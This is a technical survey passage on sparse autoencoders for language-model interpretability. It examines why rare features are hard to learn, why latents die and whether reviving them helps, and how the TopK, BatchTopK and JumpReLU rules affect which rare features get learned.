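Matching pursuit without Fisher preconditioning also did better on the rarest quarter of features than on all features together. This suggests that the features in this test are common enough for other methods to learn well. Even the rarest occurs in one sample in 2,000, so it appears about 100,000 times in a training run of 200 million samples. By comparison, the feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appeared only 800 times in 8 billion tokens.

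Early in training in one experiment, BeFOND was learning rare features faster than plain gradient descent but was still far from detecting them reliably. Vafaii and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.280 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates, or about 2 million samples. By then the very rarest features had appeared about 1,000 times each. The settings differ too much from a language model's for a direct comparison, but the result gives little reason to expect that preconditioning would make 800 noisy examples enough.

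### Does the gain come from better learning or better inference?

To separate the effects of the two changes, Vafaii and colleagues compared three versions: one with Fisher preconditioning for both inference and learning, one with it only for inference, and one without it. The two versions that learned the decoder without preconditioning scored below 0.280 on the rarest quarter even after 100,000 updates, whereas the full version reached that score after 1,000.

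The most relevant comparison is between the full version and the one with only preconditioned inference, which suggests that decoder learning is the main cause of the difference. But the researchers tuned each version's learning rate and other settings separately, so the versions differ in more than the gradient. They also did not report results for preconditioned learning with plain inference.

Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since most SAEs are trained with Adam. The mean-field method, which combines repeated inference with Adam, reached 0.726. Adam may therefore close much of the gap, although this method also differs from BeFOND in its inference.

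Another experiment kept the learning rule the same but removed the interactions that let latents suppress each other during inference. Removing them had the largest effect when features overlapped heavily. With 4,096 latents and activations of only 256 dimensions, the average match between learned and true directions fell from 0.69 to 0.28.

Better inference thus improves the dictionary as well as feature detection, because the decoder learns from the activity that inference assigns. Using better inference only after training seems to help less. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with repeated inference. The replacement did not close the gap in feature recovery.

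### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND and several other methods on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents. They used two tests from SAEBench. Sparse probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognise a concept from the activity of a single latent, averaged over 113 tasks. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one attribute, such as a city's country, without disturbing others.

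| Method, 524,288 latents | Training tokens | Single-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND has a substantial advantage on RAVEL but only a small one in probing. With five latents per concept instead of one, BeFOND's probing accuracy was 0.817 and BatchTopK's was 0.814. However, BeFOND's single-latent accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, compared with about 0.6 points for the two BatchTopK methods.

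BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing score after only about 6 million tokens, but the two had different inputs. Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations for the SAEs they trained, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, while the Gemma Scope SAEs used their original preprocessing.

None of these results shows that BeFOND finds rarer features in a language model. Neither test includes scores by concept frequency. In 50 million tokens, a feature that occurs once per 10 million tokens appears about five times, and one whose frequency is the inverse of the largest dictionary's size appears about 95 times. A direct test would be to repeat the search for elements and cities of known frequency, using BeFOND and an ordinary SAE trained on the same tokens.

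Such a test would be slow with the current software. BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to process the same number of tokens. With 524,288 latents, 1 million tokens took 989 seconds on eight Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At those speeds, 8 billion tokens would take BeFOND about three months, compared with six and a half days for BatchTopK. BeFOND may need fewer tokens to reach a given average score, but the training text must still be long enough for a rare feature to appear in it.

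### Preconditioning an ordinary SAE

An approach that takes less computation might be to keep the ordinary encoder and change only how the decoder learns. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tried this on a TopK SAE, using the average products of the latents' activities as the preconditioner, which plays the same role as $\mathbf{E}$ above. Because the SAE keeps its encoder, this isolates the effect of better learning more closely than BeFOND does.

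Picozzi added artificial features with known directions to real activations from the language model Pythia-410M. The added signal was half as strong as the background. With preconditioning, the average similarity between the learned and true directions rose from 0.167 to 0.480, with an increase in all three pairs of runs.

This suggests that preconditioning can help even without better inference. But Picozzi reports only the average similarity over the added features, which does not show whether rare features gained as much as common ones. That average was 0.480, so many latents still matched the added features poorly.

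## Why do latents die, and does reviving them recover rare features?

Ordinary training can no longer change a dead latent, whereas a latent that learns slowly still makes some progress each time its feature appears. In large dictionaries, most of the latents can end up dead. Since the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet depended on the number of live latents, reviving the dead ones might help reach rarer features. On artificial data, training recipes that left fewer dead latents detected rare features much better. But a live latent doesn't necessarily represent anything useful, and some methods of keeping latents alive make rare features harder to recover.

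### How a latent gets stuck

Before applying ReLU, latent $i$ computes $h_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$. The gradients for its encoder weights and offset are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(h_i)\,\mathbf{x} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(h_i)$$

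The slope $\mathrm{ReLU}'(h_i)$ is 1 when $h_i$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gradient for the decoder direction contains the factor $f_i$, which is also 0 when the latent is inactive. If $h_i$ is negative on every token, none of the latent's parameters change. The language model doesn't change during SAE training, so its activations will not shift in a way that reactivates the latent.

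In a TopK SAE, a latent whose $h_i$ never ranks among the $k$ largest gets no gradient, even if its $h_i$ is positive. It can become active again if the values of competing latents fall, but many never do.

### What pushes latents towards silence

The L1 penalty is one cause. Write $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the reconstruction error, and let the decoder direction have length 1. When the latent fires,

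$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = -2\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e} + \lambda$$

A training step therefore strengthens the latent only if $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Otherwise the step weakens it, so it fires on fewer tokens. Once the latent stops firing entirely, training no longer strengthens it.

New latents are especially likely to die because their decoder directions are random. If the error has length 1 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}$ is typically about 0.02 in magnitude and is negative as often as positive. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the dot product must exceed 0.05, which happens on fewer than 1% of tokens. In February 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a constant struggle with the penalty killing off latents before they find a useful direction.

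A latent for a rare feature is at risk of dying even if it already points the right way. Suppose the feature has strength 1 and the latent still fires only weakly. Each correct firing pushes the latent's offset up with a strength of about 1.9, and each mistaken one pushes it down with a strength of about 0.1, so the offset falls if mistakes outnumber correct firings by more than 19 to 1. That takes mistakes on almost 2% of tokens if the feature occurs once in a thousand tokens, but only two mistakes per million tokens if it occurs once in 10 million. Lowering the offset also removes mistakes, so the latent may become a better detector, but it may instead stop firing before its weights have adjusted.

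Adam can make this worse because, when firings are many thousands of batches apart, it moves a parameter about as far after a weak gradient as after a strong one. One mistaken firing can then undo the update from a correct one.

Latents also compete. Suppose two latents point along the same feature and one of them reaches the best strength, $a - \lambda/2$. The remaining error has length $\lambda/2$, and at exactly that length the push on the other latent is zero. From then on, any mistaken firing weakens the second latent, and correct firings don't offset this.

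Starting values also affect whether latents die. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs at OpenAI and found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. One of their two main remedies was to start each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction. A latent then fires on activations that contain some of the direction its decoder adds to the reconstruction, so its first contributions tend to reduce the error. If the two directions are chosen independently at random, about half of the early firings increase the error.

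### Overlapping directions

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the root cause is overlap between latents' directions. For a fixed dictionary, every activation has a best sparse combination of latents, and the encoder has to predict it in a single step. If a tiny change in the activation can switch the best combination to a different set of latents, a one-layer encoder cannot follow. For a given set of active latents, this sensitivity grows roughly as

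$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{D}_{\text{silent}}^{\top}\mathbf{D}_{\text{active}} \rVert}{\lambda_{\min}(\mathbf{D}_{\text{active}}^{\top}\mathbf{D}_{\text{active}})}$$

where the columns of each $\mathbf{D}$ are decoder directions and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. The numerator is large when silent latents overlap with active ones. The denominator is close to zero when some active latents nearly duplicate others.

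Chaudhry and colleagues propose the adaptive elastic net SAE, which changes the L1 penalty and adds a penalty on the squared activity of the latents. They compared it with TopK, using no revival method for either. They tested both on artificial data containing 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 directions active at a time. Each direction mixed a random part with a part shared by all, so any two had a similarity of about 0.9. The other tests used activations from Pythia 70M, with SAEs of 4,096 latents, and Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs of 131,072.

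| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, high overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Artificial, high overlap | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
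| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

When the artificial directions had no common part, every method worked reasonably well and few latents died. So overlap can cause latents to die, but a similarity of 0.9 between all pairs is extreme compared with SynthSAEBench, where a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

Experiments by Vafaii and colleagues suggest that overlap between features affects how many latents die in only some types of SAE. They varied the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench, which changes how much the features overlap, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. JumpReLU SAEs had at most three dead latents in 512 dimensions or more, but about 1,200 in 256 dimensions. Plain SAEs with an L1 penalty had none at any setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw no dead latents in plain SAEs, as long as the penalty started at zero and rose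 gradually. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the L1 penalty makes latents die whenever directions overlap, though neither study tested overlaps as large as 0.9.

The Llama results also show that the number of live latents can be a poor measure of an SAE's quality. At an L0 of about 32, the adaptive SAE had about 58,000 live latents and TopK only 16,000, yet the adaptive SAE explained less than half as much variance. The penalty on squared activity may be part of the reason. It is lower when a feature is split across several similar latents, which keeps more latents alive without adding any features. For example, two latents at strength 0.5 have a total squared activity of 0.5, while one latent at strength 1 has a squared activity of 1.

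### A penalty that falls hardest on quiet latents

The adaptive part of the method could work directly against rare features. It multiplies the L1 penalty on latent $i$ by a weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i + \epsilon}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\bar{h}_i$ is a running average of the latent's activity over all tokens, $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of that average over the most active 5% of latents, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Chaudhry and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and kept the weight between 0.01 and 10. They wanted to suppress spurious latents and remove the penalty from established ones, which it would otherwise weaken.

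But average activity is frequency times strength, so a latent that perfectly detects a rare feature looks the same as a spurious one. Any latent with less than a hundredth of the reference activity gets the maximum weight of 10. If the most active latents fire on one token in 100, the maximum weight applies to every equally strong latent that fires on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens.

Under the earlier loss formula, with $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature of frequency $p$ normally reduces the loss by $0.9p$. If the penalty is ten times as large, the reduction falls to $0.25p$, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the same tenfold increase brings it to zero. Chaudhry and colleagues explain the more even use of latents on Pythia by saying that the method penalises highly active latents more strongly, but their formula penalises them less. They do delay the weighting at the start of training,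 because a latent that stays quiet early on would otherwise receive the maximum penalty and die. The delay protects common features better than rare ones, because common features have time to become established. They did not test which features the surviving latents represented.

### When is a silent latent dead?

A healthy latent with firing frequency $p$ can by chance stay silent over the $W$ tokens that researchers use to test for dead latents. If its firings are independent, the probability is

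$$(1-p)^W \approx e^{-pW}$$

| Firing frequency | Silent over 1 million tokens | Silent over 10 million tokens | Silent over 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | practically never |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To keep the chance of a false label below 5%, $W$ must be at least $3/p$, which is 30 million tokens for a latent that fires once every 10 million. The window must be longer for real text because mentions of a rare concept cluster in a few documents, with long gaps between them.

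Mislabeling a working latent as dead does more harm during training than afterwards. Many training recipes continually try to revive latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens. At any given moment, a healthy latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead. A method that overwrites dead latents would then erase a working detector, and this would happen more often for rarer features.

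The "dead" latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw firing occasionally in SynthSAEBench were probably not working detectors of rare features. Every feature in that data occurs in at least one sample in 2,000, so a latent that tracked even the rarest feature would fire about 500 times in the million samples they checked. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. The problem was worst in SAEs with an L0 of 15, less than half the true average of 34 active features.

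### Latents that fire but represent nothing

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite problem in SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. In the widest dictionaries, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. These latents, which the paper calls the ultralow density cluster, could easily be mistaken for detectors of very rare features.

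The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated the work and found strong evidence against that reading. The latents in the cluster had almost identical encoder directions, so they all detected nearly the same thing, while their decoder directions looked random. An SAE trained from a different random seed produced the same encoder direction. Nanda couldn't work out what this direction meant from the texts on which the latents fired.

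In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic offered an explanation for the direction these encoders shared. The SAEs subtracted the decoder's constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ from each activation before encoding it. Some of the language model's neurons are only weakly active on all text, so their entries are nearly constant after the subtraction. Encoder weights of the opposite sign on those entries lower a latent's output on every token, just as a more negative offset would. Latents without a useful decoder direction kept receiving gradients that reduced their firing, and these gradients moved all their encoders the same way. On this account, the shared direction resulted from training suppressing these latents and did not represent a feature of the language model.

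Because of the cluster, a count of live latents can be too high as well as too low. Firing frequency alone cannot distinguish a latent that detects a rare feature from one that has failed. Comparing encoder directions can reveal this kind of failure, and reading the texts on which the latent fires can too, if there are enough of them.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. At intervals during training, they looked for latents that had not fired for a long time and measured the loss on a random sample of inputs. For each dead latent, they picked an input with probability proportional to the input's squared loss and reset the latent to point in that input's direction.

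A revived latent therefore starts out pointing in the direction of a whole activation that the SAE reconstructed badly. If that activation contains 51 equally strong, perpendicular features and only one lacks a latent, the revived latent's cosine similarity to the missing feature is $1/\sqrt{51}$, or 0.14. Vafaii and colleagues instead pointed the latent in the direction of the reconstruction error, which leaves out most of the features that already have latents. If the error consists of three missing features, again equally strong and perpendicular, the cosine similarity to each is 0.58.

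Picking inputs by their loss favours tokens with missing features, but not by enough to make up for rarity. If a token's squared error is 1 from other causes and a missing feature adds another 1, squaring the loss makes the token four times as likely to be picked as one without the feature. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would then account for about four picks in 10 million, so resampling a million latents would probably never pick it. A random sample of a million inputs would have only a 10% chance of containing it.

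Resampling may still reach rare features as a group, if together they cause much of the error. But a long activation also produces a large squared error, even if the SAE captures most of it. Gao and colleagues rescale all activations to the same length, and believe that one of the main effects is to give less weight to the first tokens of a text. Without rescaling, resampling could send many latents to those tokens.

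### Ghost gradients and AuxK

In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, which update dead latents gradually instead of overwriting them. The SAE makes a second reconstruction using only the dead latents, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even an inactive latent receives a gradient. An extra loss term trains the dead latents to match the error left by the live ones.

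Ghost gradients greatly improved SAEs for one-layer models but made little difference in Anthropic's first experiments on larger models. The implementation also had a bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training. When the researchers fixed the bug, the training loss got worse, and they said they did not understand well why or when the method helped.

Gao and colleagues developed a similar method called AuxK. It flags a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without a firing. On each token, AuxK takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ flagged latents with the largest inputs, typically 512 of them, and uses them to predict the error:

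$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k_{\text{aux}} \text{ dead}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ in this second reconstruction, and $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. Dead latents are ranked only against each other, so some of them receive a gradient on every token. The small $\alpha$ barely slows their learning, because Adam rescales gradients and a dead latent receives no other gradient. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to either setting. AuxK increases training compute by about 10%.

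With AuxK and matched starting directions, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead. About 15 million were alive, compared with 12 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, even though that dictionary has twice as many latents in total.

AuxK targets the error averaged over all tokens, so the factor of $p$ returns. A missing feature of strength $a$ contributes $p\,a^2$ to this average, so revived latents tend to learn the most common missing features first. The error also includes imperfect reconstruction of common features, which a revived latent can reduce without representing anything new. At best, AuxK therefore acts like a larger dictionary, lowering the threshold without changing the order in which features get latents.

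The reconstruction target for dead latents affects the result. In a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries, ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the error of the full dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead trained the dead latents in each nested part on that part's own error. This left fewer dead latents and improved average scores, especially at low L0.

AuxK can also disturb a working latent for a rare feature. If the latent goes too long without firing, AuxK may use it to predict errors unrelated to its feature. AuxK changes the latent more gradually than resampling does, but it can make many changes between two appearances of the feature.

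A live latent may also get too few examples. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the loss levelled off grew as dictionary size to the power 0.65. Ten times as many latents therefore needed only about 4.5 times as many tokens, so with the same number active per token, the average latent fired less than half as many times during training. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this trend must eventually break down, because otherwise each latent would have almost no tokens to learn from as dictionaries grew.

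### Recipes that keep latents alive from the start

In April 2024, Anthropic published a recipe for plain SAEs in which fewer than 1% of latents were dead over 10 million samples. With so few dead latents, the researchers used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and they had not seen either method lower the loss. The recipe addresses the problem of random starting directions described above by starting each latent's encoder in the same direction as its decoder and raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training. While $\lambda$ is near zero, a latent needs to match the error only slightly to grow stronger, and the shared starting direction makes such a match likely.

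The recipe also lets decoder directions have any length and includes that length in the penalty, which Anthropic considered the most important change. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training. Gao and colleagues had noticed informally that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents.

Anthropic had used this recipe for dictionaries of up to a few million latents. In the Claude dictionaries published the following month, the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size, so low death rates in moderate dictionaries may not hold in very large ones.

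A recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 for JumpReLU SAEs keeps latents alive in two further ways. One is to set the initial offsets so that each of the $m$ latents fires on a share $10{,}000/m$ of tokens. About 10,000 latents then fire on each token, and training gradually makes them more selective. In a dictionary of a million latents, each starts out firing on one token in 100. To represent a feature that occurs on one token in 10 million, a latent must become 100,000 times more selective without dying.

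The recipe also includes a small penalty for not firing:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - h_i)\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

where $\theta_i$ is the threshold of latent $i$ and $\lambda_P$ is 0.000003. Anthropic found this extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. Unlike AuxK, the penalty does not push latents towards the reconstruction error. It raises $h_i$ on every token where the latent is silent, whatever the token contains, until the latent starts to fire somewhere and the main loss can take over.

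A latent for a rare feature should stay silent on almost every token, but this penalty constantly pushes it to fire. We can roughly estimate how often it would fire by mistake as a result. Suppose the decoder direction has length 1 and each mistaken firing pushes the offset down with a gradient of size $g$. The two pushes balance when the latent fires by mistake on a fraction $\lambda_P/g$ of tokens. If $g$ is 1, that is about once in 330,000 tokens, or 30 times for every appearance of a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens. The sparsity penalty in this recipe may well make $g$ much larger, in which case the latent could be far more selective. Still, any constant reward for firing limits how rarely a latent can fire.

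### Does revival help rare features?

Reviving all the dead latents in the largest dictionary would raise the number alive from 12 million to 34 million. If the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet holds, the threshold would fall from about one in 12 million to about one in 34 million. This assumes that every revived latent finds a new feature, which the results on Llama give reason to doubt.

The best available test comes from Vafaii and colleagues, who retrained three of the SAEs from their SynthSAEBench comparison with measures against dead latents. For the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, they resampled dead latents every 2,500 updates during the first 80% of training. For BatchTopK, they used a rule called MinFire. In each batch, it first lets every latent fire on the input that activates it most, then fills the remaining places through the usual competition. The "before" figures below are averages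 over three runs, and the "after" figures are from single runs.

| SAE | Dead latents, before → after | F1, rarest quarter, before → after | F1, all features, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1,672 → 504 | 0.298 → 0.585 | 0.445 → 0.683 |
| JumpReLU | 8,092 → 367 | 0.187 → 0.729 | 0.326 → 0.849 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 5,159 → 495 | 0.405 → 0.846 | 0.546 → 0.835 |

In all three cases, detection improved more for the rarest features than it did on average. Vafaii and colleagues also divided the features into fifths by frequency. They found that more features at the rare end had a closely matching latent, and that the latents detected those features more accurately.

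But the new recipes also changed the learning-rate schedule and the target L0, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of revival. The Matryoshka SAE went from 20 active latents per sample to 35, close to the true average of 34, which could have helped rare features even if no latents had been revived. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had also used an auxiliary loss from the start, so for them the table compares weaker and stronger measures for reducing dead latents.

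For BatchTopK, revived latents can directly account for at most 0.07 of the 0.24 gain in mean F1. The number of live latents rose by 1,168, and a revived latent that detects one feature perfectly adds at most 1 to the sum of the F1 scores, which is averaged over 16,384 features. Most of the gain must have come from latents that were already alive, although reviving others may have helped them indirectly by leaving fewer features to mix together. For JumpReLU, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.47 out of a gain of 0.52, so revival could account for most of it.

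Comparisons between methods also show that keeping latents alive is not enough to recover rare features. Plain SAEs with an L1 penalty had only about 150 dead latents, fewer than any other SAE in the table, but scored 0.524 on the rarest quarter of features. The three modified SAEs had similar numbers of dead latents, but their scores on rare features ranged from 0.585 to 0.846.

This test was also much more favourable to revival than a language model would be. A batch of 1,024 samples has about a 40% chance of containing even the rarest feature, so a revived latent soon gets a useful example. The shortest window for declaring a latent dead was 100 updates, in which the rarest feature appears about 50 times, so revival was very unlikely to overwrite a healthy latent. In a language model, a latent revived for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens may die again before the feature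 appears, since only about one batch in 2,400 contains it.

MinFire, for example, would be difficult to scale to larger dictionaries. With 16,384 latents and batches of 1,024, it reserves up to 16 firings per sample, within the target of 45. With a million latents and batches of 4,096, it would reserve about 256 firings per token. A latent for the feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens could then have to fire about 2,400 times on the wrong tokens for every time it fired on the right one.

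## How do TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU change which rare features are learned?

The rule that determines which latents fire on a token also determines which latents learn from it. A plain SAE lets every latent with a positive input fire and uses an L1 penalty to discourage activity, while TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU restrict firing directly. None of these rules depends on how often a feature occurs, but they affect rare features because a latent that doesn't fire when its feature appears misses one of the few examples it could learn from.

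In this example, six latents have positive inputs on a token from a sentence about the melting point of hafnium, a rare metal. The latents' directions are perpendicular to each other. Five of the inputs each equal the strength of the matching feature. The sixth, for place names, is interference from features outside the table.

| Latent | Input | L1 penalty | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
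| Scientific text | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Metals | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Temperatures | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hafnium (rare) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Melting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place names (interference) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 column uses a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.4. TopK allows three latents per token, and BatchTopK allows an average of three per token over a batch of two. Every JumpReLU threshold is 0.6.

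### The L1 penalty

The L1 penalty lowers the best strength of every active latent by $\lambda/2$, here 0.2. This takes 10% off the scientific-text latent, 22% off the hafnium latent and 40% off the melting latent, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) explains that this shrinkage is one of the drawbacks that led researchers to TopK.

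However, the penalty doesn't limit how many latents can fire, so the hafnium latent fires and learns even on tokens where many others are active. A rare feature is still harder to learn if it is also weak. By the earlier formula, a latent for a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by $0.09p$, compared with $3.24p$ at strength 2. The weaker feature would have to be 36 times as common to lower the loss by the same amount.

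### TopK

TopK removes the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest inputs on each token:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i) & \text{if } h_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest on this token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The selected latents keep their full activations, so there is no shrinkage. The other latents get no gradient from the reconstruction. In the example, hafnium ranks fourth, so its latent learns nothing from the token, even though omitting hafnium adds 0.81 to the squared error. On a token with fewer strong features, the same input of 0.9 would be enough for the latent to be selected.

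*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK is equivalent to a sparsity penalty whose weight differs from token to token. The weight is high on tokens that involve many concepts and low on simpler ones. This disadvantages a specific concept that always appears together with several general ones, as hafnium does with metals and scientific text.

A rare feature's latent can also fail to be selected because it is only partly trained. Suppose the hafnium feature had a strength of 2.0, equal to the strongest feature on the token, but its latent's encoder direction had a similarity of only 0.5 to the feature. The latent's input would be 1.0, and it would still come fourth. Latents for common features get past this stage early in training. If a feature appears 800 times in a training run and its latent is selected on only a quarter of those tokens, the latent has 200 examples to learn from. AuxK can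 help only after the latent has been inactive long enough to count as dead.

Tokens with fewer than $k$ features cause the opposite problem. The remaining places go to any latents with positive inputs, even if those inputs are only interference. Suppose 1% of tokens have 20 spare places each, spread evenly over a million latents. Each latent then fires by mistake on one token in 5 million. This is negligible for a common feature, but the latent for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would fire by mistake twice for every time it fired correctly.

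Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how reliably TopK latents keep their places. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. For common latents, this happened at least 96% of the time in the main comparison. For rare ones, the rate depended strongly on $k$:

| Active latents allowed (k) | Rare latents that stayed active | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
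|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65% | 10% |
| 64 | 59% | 27% |
| 128 | 50% | 54% |

Dictionary size, which ranged from 3,072 to 12,288, made almost no difference, but the strength of the input mattered a great deal. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with only 0.6% for those farthest from it. In one case, a rare latent fell from 128th place to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning.

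These results don't show that a smaller $k$ detects more rare features. Raising $k$ lets in weaker activations, and the test counts those that disappear when the text is paraphrased. With a smaller $k$, many of the same latents would not have been active on the original text. "Rare" here means firing on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and Huang and colleagues excluded rarer features because they had too few examples. Even a feature that fires on 0.5% of inputs is 50,000 times as common as one that fires on one in 10 million. They also ran the paraphrase test on activations averaged over a whole text, although the SAEs had trained on single tokens.

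Huang and colleagues then added a training term to keep latents that are active on a text ranked above their competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the rate for rare latents in GPT-2 from 47% to 56%, but it made no clear difference in Gemma 2 9B. The method stabilises latents that already fire. Huang and colleagues did not test whether it helps an SAE learn features it had missed.

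Jacquier and colleagues tried a different addition to TopK, a penalty on the inputs of latents that are not in the top k. With this penalty, each latent in SAEs for image models responded to a more coherent set of images. They applied it only to latents that are in the top k somewhere in the batch, because the others have no reconstruction gradient to counteract it and would die. A very rare latent is therefore exempt in most batches. They did not report results by frequency.

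### BatchTopK

Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced a more flexible rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Instead of $k$ latents on every token, BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest inputs across a batch of $B$ tokens. This is the same as using one cutoff $\tau$ for the whole batch:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } h_i > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ set so that } Bk \text{ inputs pass}$$

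In the example, the batch has six places. The second token is a simple one with inputs of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. The six largest inputs in the batch are 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, so the hafnium token gets four places and the simple token gets two. The hafnium latent now fires and gets a gradient.

In a real batch of thousands of tokens, $\tau$ barely depends on any single token. A strong but rare feature can therefore fire even on a token where many other features compete, while a feature that is always weaker than $\tau$ never fires, however common it is. With TopK, that weak feature could still fire on tokens with less competition. Ayonrinde, who independently developed almost the same rule under the name Mutual Choice, suggested that tokens difficult to reconstruct may represent complex or rare concepts. If so, letting the number of active features vary between tokens should help rare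 features, but Ayonrinde did not test this directly.

After training, BatchTopK SAEs normally use a fixed cutoff, so that the result for a text doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as switching to JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. A single threshold suits latents with similar scales, but it works less well if a rare feature's latent has consistently small pre-activations, since training can correct that only on tokens where the latent fires.

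Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity. They did not directly assess whether its latents are interpretable, and better average reconstruction is weak evidence about which rare features it learns.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and learns it during training:

$$f_i = h_i\,H(h_i-\theta_i)$$

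Here $H$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. An input above the threshold passes through unchanged. The loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every active latent, whatever its strength, so the penalty doesn't cause shrinkage.

In the example, hafnium passes its threshold of 0.6 regardless of which other features are active on the token or in the batch. This could be a big advantage for weak rare features, because a latent with little interference could have a low threshold, although training has to find that threshold.

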